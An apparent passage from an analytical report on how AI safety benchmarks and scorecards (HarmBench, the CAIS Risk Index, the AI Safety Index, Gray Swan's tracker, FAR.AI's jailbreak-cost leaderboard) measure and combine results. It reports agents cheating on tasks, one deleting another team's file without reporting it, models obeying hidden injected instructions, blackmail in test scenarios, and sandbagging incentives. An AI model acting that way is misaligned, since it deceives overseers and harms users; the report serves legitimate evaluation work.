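Ren and colleagues compared safety benchmarks with capability. Later audits also compared the safety benchmarks with one another, including after controlling for capability. Desai and colleagues collected 39 safety benchmarks. Those labelled as tests of bias, refusal or unsafe content detection often had correlations near or below zero with others under the same label. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. The overall findings held for models released before and after October 2024. Desai and colleagues caution that weak correlations may mean safety has many parts, not that the tests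 are bad.

Wang and colleagues add that confounding can depend on how a benchmark is scored. Using the same model verdicts on R-Judge, they found a correlation of 0.71 between balanced accuracy and the knowledge test MMLU, but only 0.16 between the share of safe records recognised and MMLU.

They then compared the benchmarks with three outside tests: success on retail tasks, avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and resisting jailbreaks. The table gives the correlations after adjusting for MMLU and GPQA scores, with 95% intervals. The comparisons cover 19 to 21 models.

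| Safety score | Retail tasks | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge (safe records recognised) | −0.09 (−0.62 to +0.41) | +0.37 (−0.16 to +0.74) | −0.11 (−0.73 to +0.56) |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 (−0.28 to +0.62) | +0.28 (−0.30 to +0.57) | +0.21 (−0.36 to +0.67) |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 (−0.79 to +0.23) | +0.13 (−0.39 to +0.59) | +0.72 (+0.17 to +0.97) |

Eight of the nine intervals include zero, so only AgentHarm's link with jailbreaks is distinguishable from chance. Even that link is fragile, because two models had no valid AgentHarm result, and if both had scored 0.90, its interval would also include zero. The other eight results don't rule out a relationship, since a sample of 18 models can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more. Still, nobody has shown that these scores predict much beyond what they test directly.

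Capability had no consistent relationship with safety in these data, so measuring a model's capability can't replace testing its safety. More capable models were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks among the first 21 models, but the correlation weakened from −0.44 to −0.16 across 40. Models of similar capability also differed widely. On a scale where 1 means never blackmailing or leaking, o3-mini scored 0.99, Grok 4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19.

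### Does HarmBench measure a single trait?

A single benchmark is also an average of many questions, and those questions may not measure the same thing either. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain the scores of 81 models on four of the five benchmarks averaged by HELM Safety, a leaderboard run at Stanford University.

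Three of the four benchmarks were saturated, with average pass rates of 92% to 94%. They count towards HELM Safety's average but can hardly separate the models, so their effective weight must be well below their nominal weight. The average pass rate on HarmBench was 67%, which left enough variation to study. Of the 398 HarmBench questions the researchers used, 199 are direct harmful requests, 99 put the request in a longer context, and 100 ask for copyrighted text.

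Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results, fitted IRT models to the rest and tested how well each model predicted the hidden results. They measured this by log-loss, the average of −ln(probability assigned to the actual result), so lower is better. The last column converts log-loss back into a typical probability.

| Traits assumed | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
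|---|---|---|
| One (best version) | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three (direct, contextual, copyright) | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven (by subject of the harm) | 0.255 | 77% |

A statistical model with three traits outperformed one with a single trait in every repetition, and Stewart and colleagues conclude that the HarmBench score doesn't isolate a single trait. Copyright is the clearest exception to a single-trait account, because a model's ability to reproduce a protected text depends largely on whether it memorised the text in training, which has little to do with its willingness to refuse.

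The evidence for two separate traits is weaker on the other questions. Ability on direct requests correlated at 0.785 with ability on contextual ones. Without the copyright questions, using two traits instead of one lowered the log-loss from 0.293 to 0.278, which raises the typical probability given to the actual result only from about 75% to 76%. Part of that gain may come from a poor fit of the one-trait formula. On the full set of questions, that type of formula did worse than a simpler special case of itself, so the calculation had probably missed its best solution. A HarmBench score without copyright therefore seems a reasonable summary of how readily a model refuses, though it may not measure only that.

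In their second test, Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI and Anthropic models. If one trait explained the results, models with the same overall refusal ability should pass each question equally often, regardless of developer. On 13 of the 398 questions, they did not. When the researchers matched the models separately on direct, contextual and copyright questions, only one such question remained. Two models can therefore get the same total from different strengths, which a comparison of totals hides. The drop from 13 to one does not prove that the developers' models are otherwise alike, because matching on a narrower score can also remove real differences in that area. The test also included only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models.

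### A composite as a value judgement

A publisher could reply that a safety composite isn't meant to measure one trait. *Confirmatory Composite Analysis* distinguishes concepts that researchers assume exist in nature, such as abilities and attitudes, from concepts that people design. A company's "marketing mix" is a designed concept, and a weighted sum is a legitimate way to express it. The Apgar score is similar. On this view, "safety" is a list of things people want from a model, and the weights reflect how much they want each one.

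The reply is sound but limited. Factor analysis cannot refute a designed composite, because the composite's parts need not correlate. Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite can rank models by overall safety, and that such a ranking is enough for some purposes. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ask for the weights to be justified but do not ask for composites to be abandoned.

The weights in a composite score express a value judgement only if somebody chose them. *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* points out that changing either the indicators or the weights changes what a composite means. In a plain average, each subject's weight depends on how many tests researchers happen to have published on it.

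The earlier example averaged two refusal tests with one test of answering harmless requests, so one percentage point of refusing harmful requests counts as much as two points of answering harmless ones. If 1 request in 100 is harmful, a model receives 99 harmless requests for every harmful one, and the average counts one harmful answer as equal to 2 × 99 = 198 needless refusals. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, the figure is 2 × 999 = 1,998. Either figure might be defensible for instructions on making a weapon, but absurd for a rude joke. The benchmarks also use unusually difficult requests, so error rates in ordinary use would differ. A publisher could start from the harms, decide how many needless refusals should equal one harmful answer, and calculate the weights from that.

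If nobody can defend a set of weights, the scores can stay separate. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) report an exploratory audit of ten models and recommend separate scores for capability, robust behaviour and what companies disclose about their governance.

Even if a composite is called a value judgement, it still includes the errors in its parts, whatever their weights. For example, an F1 score may reward giving the same answer every time, or a bias test may penalise poor reasoning.

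A designed composite also gives up the main advantage of measuring a single trait. If one trait made models safe, a high score would be a reason to expect good behaviour when a new danger appeared, but a high total across separate behaviours is not. In the data from Wang and colleagues, models that did well on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent refuses harmful requests, tended to do slightly worse on InjecAgent, which tests whether it resists instructions hidden in content such as emails. The correlation was −0.33 across 19 models. A firm that had tested its agent only for the first behaviour would therefore have no reason to feel reassured about the second.

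## How do published safety scorecards reach their grades?

Two well-known safety scorecards average their evidence into one rating, and two others keep their measurements mostly separate. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, averages six tests in the Risk Index on its AI Dashboard, which its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* introduced in late 2025. A panel of experts grades companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security, gives a separate result for each test in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, estimates what it would cost to defeat a model's safeguards, and announced its first results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

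| | Risk Index | AI Safety Index | Frontier Hazard Tracker | AI Security Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it rates | Models | Companies | Models | Models' safeguards |
| Evidence | Six tests | Company documents, a survey, news reports, public benchmarks | 17 benchmarks with private questions | Attempts to get help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks |
| Rule of combination | Plain average | Average of experts' grades in each domain, then of six domains | No overall grade | Estimated cost of a reliable break |
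| Who judges | CAIS runs the tests | Seven outside experts | Gray Swan runs the tests | FAR.AI runs the tests |
| Do the judges know the names? | Testers do, but they score what the model does | Yes | Testers do, but they score what the model does | Testers do, but they score what the model does |

A model's name could still affect its grade on the three scorecards that use tests, if whoever labels its output can see which model wrote it. Company names could influence the AI Safety Index much more, because its experts form an overall opinion of companies they already know.

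### Six tests with equal weight

At its launch, the Risk Index consisted of these tests:

- **Virology Capabilities Test (refusal set):** how useful a model is at answering biology questions that could serve research or misuse
- **Agent Red Teaming:** how well it resists jailbreaks
- **Humanity's Last Exam, Miscalibration:** how overconfident it is on very hard academic questions
- **MASK:** how easily pressure makes it state something false on purpose
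- **Machiavelli:** whether it deceives or exploits others in text-based scenarios
- **TextQuests Harm:** how likely it is to do deliberate harm in text adventure games

The index runs from 0 to 100, and lower is safer. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average at the time, 33.6, which does not mean that it behaved badly a third of the time. Six scores of about 34 would give that average, but so would two scores of 100 and four near zero, which should worry a buyer much more.

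The index weights its six tests equally, so ten points of overconfidence on exam questions count as much as ten points of help with dangerous virology. Two of the tests are set in text-based games or scenarios, which makes behaviour in fiction a third of the index. If both tests measure the same tendency, that tendency counts twice. If models' scores vary more on some tests than on others, those tests will also have more influence on how the models compare overall.

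Differences in capability can also confound the overconfidence test. Suppose two models both report 80% confidence in their answers, but one gets 20% right and the other 50%. The second model's Risk Index is 5 points lower only because it answers more questions correctly.

None of the six tests checks whether a model answers harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would do well on at least the virology and jailbreak tests. The dashboard partly makes up for this by ranking capability separately. At launch, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on both capability rankings but ninth on the Risk Index, a difference that a single combined score would have hidden.

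### How a panel grades a company

The Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index covers nine companies, which the institute chose partly from Arena's leaderboard. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a 35-question survey. They then sorted the evidence into grading sheets for 37 indicators in six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | Examples | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
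|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, incidents, military use | B− | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Risk thresholds, oversight | B− | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling future AI | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection of whistleblowers | B | C | C− |
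| Information sharing | 10 | Published rules for models, positions on regulation | B+ | B− | B− |
| **Overall** | 37 | | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

Meta received a D+ (1.32), Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D− (0.88 and 0.87), and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F (0.65, 0.47 and 0.33). (One sentence in the index gives OpenAI a C+, but its tables and the two-page summary from the Future of Life Institute give a C.)

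Seven experts in machine learning and AI governance graded the companies, each in the domains that suited their expertise. For each company in a domain, a panellist chose one letter grade and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

The six domains count equally, however many indicators each contains. If a panellist weights all the indicators in a domain equally, each one in safety frameworks makes up about 4% of the overall score and each one in information sharing less than 2%. Panellists may weight indicators differently, so nobody outside the panel can calculate the effective weights. Averaging the domains also lets a high grade in one partly offset a low grade in another. Anthropic's B+ for information sharing helps make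 up for its D+ in existential safety, where a panellist called its plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

Four of the nine indicators in the current harms domain are public safety benchmarks: two from Stanford's HELM project, one called TrustLLM, and a set from CAIS. If the indicators in the domain were weighted equally, these four would make up 4/9 × 1/6, or about 7%, of the overall score. Their faults therefore affect the company grades but can't change them much. Agreement between the AI Safety Index and the Risk Index is slightly less impressive than it looks, because CAIS's tests contribute to both.

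The letter grades depend heavily on rounding. The published grades fit a rule of always rounding down. Anthropic's 2.66 received a C+, which is worth 2.3, although it is much closer to the 2.7 of a B−. Rounding to the nearest grade would raise six of the nine companies, giving Anthropic a B−, OpenAI a C+ and xAI a D−, and would leave Mistral with the only F. The finding that no company did better than a C+ is true under the index's own rule, but Anthropic missed a B− by only 0.04 points. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C since the previous edition could also be a change of as little as 0.02 points.

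Companies can also get low grades because they disclose little. The five companies that returned the survey all ranked above the four that didn't. Careful companies may simply be more open, but returning the survey also earns marks directly, because it is itself an indicator, and gives panellists evidence they would otherwise lack. The institute acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. Panellists disagreed on how to treat missing evidence about whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of reported incidents.

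### Could the panel be grading reputations?

The same three companies lead in every domain. They may be more careful than the rest in every respect, or panellists may have let a general impression of each company affect its grades in every domain. The evidence did move some grades away from expectations. The panel judged Alibaba Cloud's benchmark results "stronger than expected" and gave it a C− for current harms, above Meta's D−, and it criticised Anthropic, the overall leader, for its military work. This shows that panellists read the evidence, but the companies' names may still have influenced them.

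The index's methodology and results include no measure of agreement among the panellists, and the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential. This matters more if the panellists disagreed widely. Suppose four panellists grade each domain and their grades for one company have a standard deviation of 0.7, about two steps on the letter scale. The standard error for a domain is then 0.7 ÷ √4 = 0.35. For the overall score, it is 0.35 ÷ √6 = 0.14 if panellists' errors in different domains are unrelated. Neither the 0.27 gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind nor the 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would be distinguishable from chance. The overall error would be larger if a panellist who is generous to a company in one domain is generous to it in all of them.

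Publishing the panellists' individual grades without their names would show how much they disagree, and whether those who grade a company generously in one domain also do so in others. But even perfect agreement would not rule out a reputation effect, as with the doctors who rated hospitals.

Researchers could test whether a company's reputation affects its grades by giving graders a fictional safety framework and telling half of them that it came from Anthropic and half that it came from xAI. The framework would need to be fictional because experts would recognise a real one by its job titles and terminology. An easier check would be to ask panellists what grades they expect to give before they open the grading sheets. If those expectations predicted their final grades better than an outsider's grades based on the same sheets did, reputation would be a likely reason, although experts may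 also know relevant facts that the sheets leave out.

### What a rate conveys

Unlike a grade, the result of Gray Swan's reward hacking test shows how often something goes wrong. It is the percentage of runs in which an agent cheats instead of doing the task properly. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), Faisal describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant run five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

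Among 20 models, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. A firm that uses agents for similar tasks can weigh these rates against the cost of checking the agents' work, which it can't do with a letter grade such as C+.

The rate is still an average, so it doesn't show where the cheating happens. A model would score 0.8% if it cheated 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24, or if it cheated 0.8% of the time in all 25. In the first case, a firm could keep the agent away from one kind of task, but it would need the results for each scenario to know that.

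A cheating rate also depends on the test, so percentages from CAIS, Gray Swan and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) are not interchangeable. CAIS's benchmark, CheatBench, gave Claude Opus 5.5 a rate of 11% in October, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, and the next lowest rate was 39%. Gray Swan's figure for Opus 5.5 is 4.1%, and several OpenAI models, some of them newer, did as well or better on its test. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. AISI calls its rates lower bounds because the AI monitor that looks for such cases may miss some.

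Failure rates also need a stated number of attempts. On Gray Swan's chemical misuse test, GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards failed on 1.4% of single attempts. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one failure in 15 would be 1 − 0.986¹⁵, or about 19%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gemini 4 Argon followed instructions hidden in its reading material 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. Argon therefore showed much stronger resistance per attempt despite the higher percentage, though to a different threat.

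Gray Swan has good reason not to average its tests, because the ranking of the models changes from test to test. For example, two Google models ranked first and second on the hidden instructions test, but a third came last on the cheating test.

### What a price conveys

FAR.AI expresses the strength of safeguards as the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which it defines as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area. In July 2026, it tested four models under identical conditions:

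| Model | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | More than $14,000 (none found) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | More than $14,000 (none found) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |

The strongest safeguards were at least 240 times as expensive to defeat as the weakest. Letter grades could rank the models in the same order but couldn't show that ratio. A price can also be compared with an attacker's budget, and almost anyone can afford $58. A single figure per model can hide weak spots here too, since defeating just Grok 4.5's safeguards against cyber attacks cost $24.

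The $14,000 figure is a lower limit, and nobody knows how far above it the true costs are. It therefore can't show which of the top two models is stronger or be averaged with the other prices. FAR.AI also cautions that its prices assume a low-effort attacker using its own tools. An expert could find many more ways in, up to ten times as many for some models. The price also doesn't reflect how much harm a successful attacker could do. A model that knows little about weapons is less dangerous, even if it is cheap to break into, than a more expensive one that knows a lot about them.

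FAR.AI adds that if one model refuses an attacker, the attacker will probably try another. The public's safety therefore depends largely on the capable model with the weakest safeguards that attackers can reach, and the average across models is a poor measure of it. A company choosing one model for its own product can reasonably look at that model's price alone.

### Rating a model and rating its maker

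Models from the same company can behave very differently. Gray Swan found cheating rates of 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, all from Google DeepMind. The company's single grade of C doesn't show buyers that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated far more often than the other two. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) tells business readers that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use.

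Testing a model can't reveal how its maker will behave. The AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if they approached certain danger thresholds. It also found that OpenAI had completed some external testing only after a period of broad internal use. These facts matter to a regulator or an engineer deciding where to work, and they apply to future models too, whereas test results apply only to the version tested. The flagship models that the panel considered in June already have successors.

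Mistral told Axios, for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the AI Safety Index penalises developers of open-weight models, because businesses that use Mistral's models add the safety controls they need. The objection is partly valid for one indicator, which measures whether a company prevents customers from disabling a model's safeguards through further training. A developer can hardly do that once it has released the model's weights. But Mistral also didn't publish a safety framework or answer the survey, and it could have done both while releasing open weights.

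FAR.AI's ranking of four models matches the AI Safety Index's ranking of the companies that made them, with Anthropic and OpenAI first, then Google DeepMind, then xAI. FAR.AI published its results after the index came out, so the index's panel could not have copied them. A random ordering of four companies would match one time in twelve, so the agreement is encouraging but weak evidence that the company grades reflect something about the models.

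### Funding and interests

Gray Swan has the most obvious commercial ties. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. An OpenAI model came first on its cheating test. The customer relationships don't seem to have led to good results, since models from Google DeepMind and xAI had the two highest cheating rates. But a board seat is a closer tie, and the published scores can't rule out that it influenced the test's design.

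Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It keeps its questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from repeating the tests. It could let another laboratory rerun them in confidence. The company also has an interest in alarming results, because it sells protection against the kinds of failure it measures. In May, it announced $40 million in new investment to expand that business (Gray Swan, 2026).

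The nonprofits have causes to promote. The newsletter that introduced the Risk Index also asked readers to donate to CAIS, and FAR.AI launched its leaderboard together with a minimum standard that it wants governments to consider for procurement. The Future of Life Institute exists to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could reject that call and still have good safety practices. The institute says it chose panellists without conflicts of interest, but some of them lead organisations that campaign on AI policy. Their convictions could lead them to grade every company harshly without changing the ranking, but the ranking would change if they favoured companies whose politics they share.

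Companies that make models have also begun to influence the scorecards. Nvidia and Microsoft developed the list of risks used in the new Artificial Analysis Safety Index, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). The index compares open-weight models, which Nvidia makes, with proprietary ones. Nvidia is also working with Gray Swan on 12 new benchmarks. One of Nvidia's models had the worst result on Gray Swan's existing test of hidden instructions, following them 94.3% of the time.

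Formal independence rules may not remove these pressures. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators amid doubts about the field's independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the AI Evaluator Forum's rules for not covering evaluators' pending job offers or their donors' undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also argues that the rules can't deal with the influence of future access. An evaluator who hopes to test a developer's next model before release has a reason to be lenient about the current one. Testing models after release, through access any customer can buy, largely avoids this problem but comes too late to prevent a dangerous release.

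## Should safety and capability share one number?

Whether safety and capability should share one number depends on what the number is used to decide, because capability can count for or against a model. A firm buying a coding assistant wants it to be both capable and safe. A regulator deciding which models need supervision worries most about one that is capable and unsafe, since an incompetent model can do little damage. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an earlier rating of 57 AI tools for biology, which marked 15 amber, for case-by-case follow-up, and 13 red, for high concern. Several of the red tools were marked for abilities such as predicting mutations that could help a pandemic virus evade immunity. A vaccine developer might want some of them for the same abilities.

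A combined score can mislead someone tracking progress over the years. Suppose typical capability rises from 50 to 80 in a year while typical safety stays at 60. The average of the two rises from 55 to 70, even though models can now do more harm when their safeguards fail.

Publishers still sometimes offer one rating to everybody. Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Overview* (2025) presents a report card for AI buyers, builders and regulators. The report card scores each model daily on transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation, so a well-known name can directly raise a model's risk rating.

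### Four ways to combine two scores

Three invented models show how much a single score depends on the rule for combining safety and capability. Hazard is capability × (1 − safety), with safety as a fraction. Model A has a capability of 90 and a safety of 0.4, so its hazard is 90 × (1 − 0.4) = 54.

| Model | Capability | Safety | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Safety gate of 60, then capability | Hazard (lower is better) |
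|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 65 | 60 | Excluded | 54 |
| B | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 23 |
| C | 40 | 90 | 65 | 60 | 40 | 4 |

The arithmetic mean produces a three-way tie, the geometric mean and the gate both favour B, and the hazard measure favours C.

The arithmetic mean gives a point of safety the same value as a point of capability at every level. Changing the weights breaks the tie between A, B and C. A comes first if safety has less than half the weight, and C comes first if it has more than half. No choice of weights ranks B, the balanced model, above both specialists.

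The geometric mean favours balance because an extra point counts for more on whichever measure has the lower score. At Model A's scores, one extra point of safety is worth about 2.25 points of capability (90 ÷ 40). At Model C's scores, it is worth only 0.44. The rule penalises low capability as much as low safety, which is why A and C both get 60. A buyer might accept that, but a regulator has no reason to mark a model down for low capability.

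*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) combines scores for ten abilities, such as planning and memory, in a weighted geometric mean and sets minimum scores for each level of autonomy. Penalising systems with uneven scores makes more sense there, since an agent that plans well but forgets the plan isn't much use.

A geometric mean also needs care with zeros, because a single 0 makes the whole composite 0, however good the other results are. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) combines four safety results for 12 models this way after min-max scaling, which gives the worst model on each result a 0. The same method would give the invented models A and C a total of 0 and B a total of 50, although they don't differ that much on any measure. The researchers use their composite only to describe the models. They also point out that two of its four parts correlate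 at 0.996, so it counts nearly the same thing twice.

Under a safety gate, no amount of capability can make up for a safety score below the pass mark. If capability alone ranks the models that pass, extra safety doesn't affect their order. Small differences in score can also determine whether a model near the pass mark passes. If Model B's true safety score is 65 and the test has a standard error of 5 points, B would fall below the pass mark of 60 about one time in six. A harder test that lowered every safety score by 10 points would also exclude B, so the publisher has to set the pass mark for a particular version of a test.

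Developers' own safety policies use a more flexible gate. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes two thresholds. One identifies abilities that could enable extreme harm if the developer released the model without further safeguards. The other determines whether a model with those abilities is safe enough to release once the safeguards are in place. A scorecard could similarly require a safety score of at least 80 from any model that scores above 60 for capability. A and B would both fail, and C would pass because it isn't capable enough to trigger the requirement. B's safety score of 65 would be acceptable if its capability score were 60 or lower.

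The hazard measure never gives credit for capability, so a model that can do nothing gets a perfect 0. That is acceptable for deciding what to supervise, but useless for deciding what to buy. A buyer could subtract the hazard from the benefit:

value = capability − k × hazard

Here k is how many points of capability the buyer would give up to avoid one point of hazard.

| k | Model A | Model B | Model C |
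|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 54 | 38 |
| 1 | 36 | 42 | 36 |
| 2 | −18 | 20 | 32 |

Model A is best when k is below 0.8, B is best when k is between 0.8 and about 1.33, and C is best above that. When k is 1, the formula simplifies to capability × safety, which ranks models in the same order as the geometric mean. A publisher who chooses the geometric mean has therefore set k at 1, perhaps without realising it. A firm that uses a model to draft adverts is unlikely to choose the same k as one that lets it handle patients' records.

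### A real risk index

Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, follows the organisation's Risk Index, which rises with capability and falls with safety, so capability counts against a model. The index is on Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers in four areas: cyber offence, biological risk, chemical risk and loss of control. Each model gets a capability score and a safety score in each area. In biology, for example, the capability tests include troubleshooting laboratory protocols, and the safety tests measure how often the model refuses harmful questions.

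In the year before the report, the highest Risk Index of any model rose by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biological risk, 17% in chemical risk and 50% in loss of control.

These rises don't necessarily mean that safeguards got worse. The hazard formula moves in the same directions as the Risk Index, so it can serve as a rough check. The best scores on three cyber tests rose over the year from 68.9 to 88.0, from 55.4 to 91.7 and from 25 to 40. Their average rose by 47%, and the hazard would have risen by the same amount if safety had not changed. For the hazard to rise by only 31%, the unsafe share, 1 − safety, would have to fall by 11%, as it would if a safety score improved from 50 to 55.5. The riskiest model need not be the one with the best test scores, so this shows only that safeguards could have improved while the index set a record, not that they did.

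The report's comparison of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, with other models fits this. The reasoning models were far more capable but about equally safe, so capability must account for most of their extra risk. But capability doesn't fully determine risk, since the GPT and Claude families had consistently low Risk Indices even though the most capable models were mostly proprietary.

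A product is also very sensitive to small changes in safety when safety is high. With capability unchanged, a fall in safety from 95 to 90 doubles the hazard, while a fall from 50 to 45 raises it by only 10%. In August 2026, Concordia AI announced that risk indices had risen "severalfold" as multiple models crossed a key threshold. More capable models could explain the rise, but so could modest drops in the safety scores of models that had been very safe. Version 2.0 of the platform had also launched in July, so readers need old models re-scored under the new version to know how much of the rise came from the models.

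The first report measures change by the highest risk score recorded so far, which can never fall and tends to rise as more models are tested. Suppose risk scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10. The highest of 15 models would score about 57 on average, and the highest of 50 would score about 62, a rise of 9% with no change in the kind of models developers produce. The highest score is still the right one to watch if attackers can choose their model, but a chart of the typical model's score would help readers interpret it.

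Open-weight models are hard to score on any hazard measure because people who download them can train their safeguards away. The first report found that these models were broadly on a par with proprietary models in capability and safety, except for lower safety scores in biology. But if Model C were open-weight and someone reduced its safety from 90 to 0, its hazard would rise from 4 to 40, well above B's 23. A regulator would need to test open-weight models both with and without their safeguards.

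Index builders must also avoid counting the same capability twice. Ren and colleagues treated low scores on WMDP, a test of weapons knowledge, as a sign of safety, while Concordia AI's platform uses the test's cyber and chemical questions to measure capability. An index that did both would penalise a model twice for the same knowledge.

### For and against a single number

The main argument for one number is that anyone choosing a model will weigh safety against capability anyway. If a firm has a capability score and ten safety results, somebody there will decide, at least roughly, how much each result matters. Those private weights may be inconsistent, and colleagues can't check them, whereas a published formula can be criticized. For example, *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* lists what went into its composite, so readers can see the double counting.

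If a scorecard has no formula for combining conflicting results, readers may also rely on the developer's reputation. Leaving out the total would then give reputation more influence.

This is a good argument for publishing a scorecard's weights, but a weaker one for giving everyone the same weights. A firm's private judgement at least reflects how it plans to use the model, whereas a publisher has to guess how the model will be used.

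The most serious argument against one number is that strong results in some areas can offset a dangerous weakness in another. *DeepSight* (2026), which introduces a set of tools for safety testing, reports results for 14 models on nine kinds of severe risk. Kimi K2 Thinking had the best overall score but the worst score for manipulation. GLM-4.5-Air came last overall but first on one of the nine tests. A firm that needed a model to talk to vulnerable customers would choose badly if it picked the one with the best overall score. These scores covered only safety. If capability were added, a model could also offset a dangerous weakness by being more capable.

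A total also looks more precise than it is. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) presents the Systemic Risk Index, which applies 19 public benchmarks to the four kinds of risk in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Its overview gives xAI 59.6 points and Z.ai 59.3. If each of the benchmarks' 1,188 questions were a single pass-or-fail test, a score near 60 would have a standard error of about 1.4 points. Testing both companies on the same questions reduces the error in the gap between them, but a 0.3-point gap still shouldn't influence anyone's choice.

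The third objection is that developers will work on whatever raises the total with the least effort. Under the arithmetic mean, five more points of either capability or safety raise Model A's total by 2.5, so its developer might as well improve whichever is easier. Under the geometric mean, five more points of safety raise the total by 3.6, compared with 1.6 for capability, which gives the developer a stronger incentive to improve safety. With a gate at 60, A gets no credit for raising its safety score to 45 or 55. That could discourage a developer far below the pass mark, and a developer just above it has no reason to keep improving safety.

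The hazard measure creates an incentive to do worse on capability tests, because a lower score makes a model look safer. If Model A deliberately scored 60 instead of 90, its hazard would drop from 54 to 36 with no change in how much it could help an attacker. A regulator who uses a hazard measure therefore has to check that low capability scores don't come from deliberate underperformance, which evaluators call sandbagging.

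Publishing separate scores for safety and capability stops a developer from hiding a poor safety result behind a gain in capability. It doesn't prevent gaming, since a developer can still train for each test.

### Designs in between

A publisher can list separate scores with no total. Gray Swan does this on its tracker in 78 reports, each with all the results for one model. The report on Gemini 4 Neon, for instance, lists its cheating rate, a 5.7% chance of breaking its chemical safeguards in one attempt, and a 6.2% chance for its biological safeguards. These figures describe different failures, and a buyer can ignore those that don't apply.

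A profile can also include a partial total. Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *HearsayBench*, tested 15 models on 400 requests for advice from people whose circumstances rule out the obvious solutions. One is a student in the United States who can't attend her father's burial because of a travel ban. An AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 5. The total covers how well the model understood the situation, whether the person could follow the advice, tone and honesty. It leaves out how safe the advice was:

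| Model | Total without safety | Safety of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.39 | 3.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.99 | 2.86 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.60 | 3.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.44 | 2.95 |

Iranmanesh and colleagues say they keep safety separate because it doesn't track the total, but their published scores don't really support this. Safety and the total correlate at 0.95 across all 15 models, and still at 0.70 among the 11 with totals above 3. The table suggests a better reason, which is that a combined score would have rewarded GPT-6.1 Sol for sounding caring and honest while its advice could still get someone punished by an employer or family. That model has an excellent total, but its advice is only moderately safe and no safer than that of Kimi K2.6.

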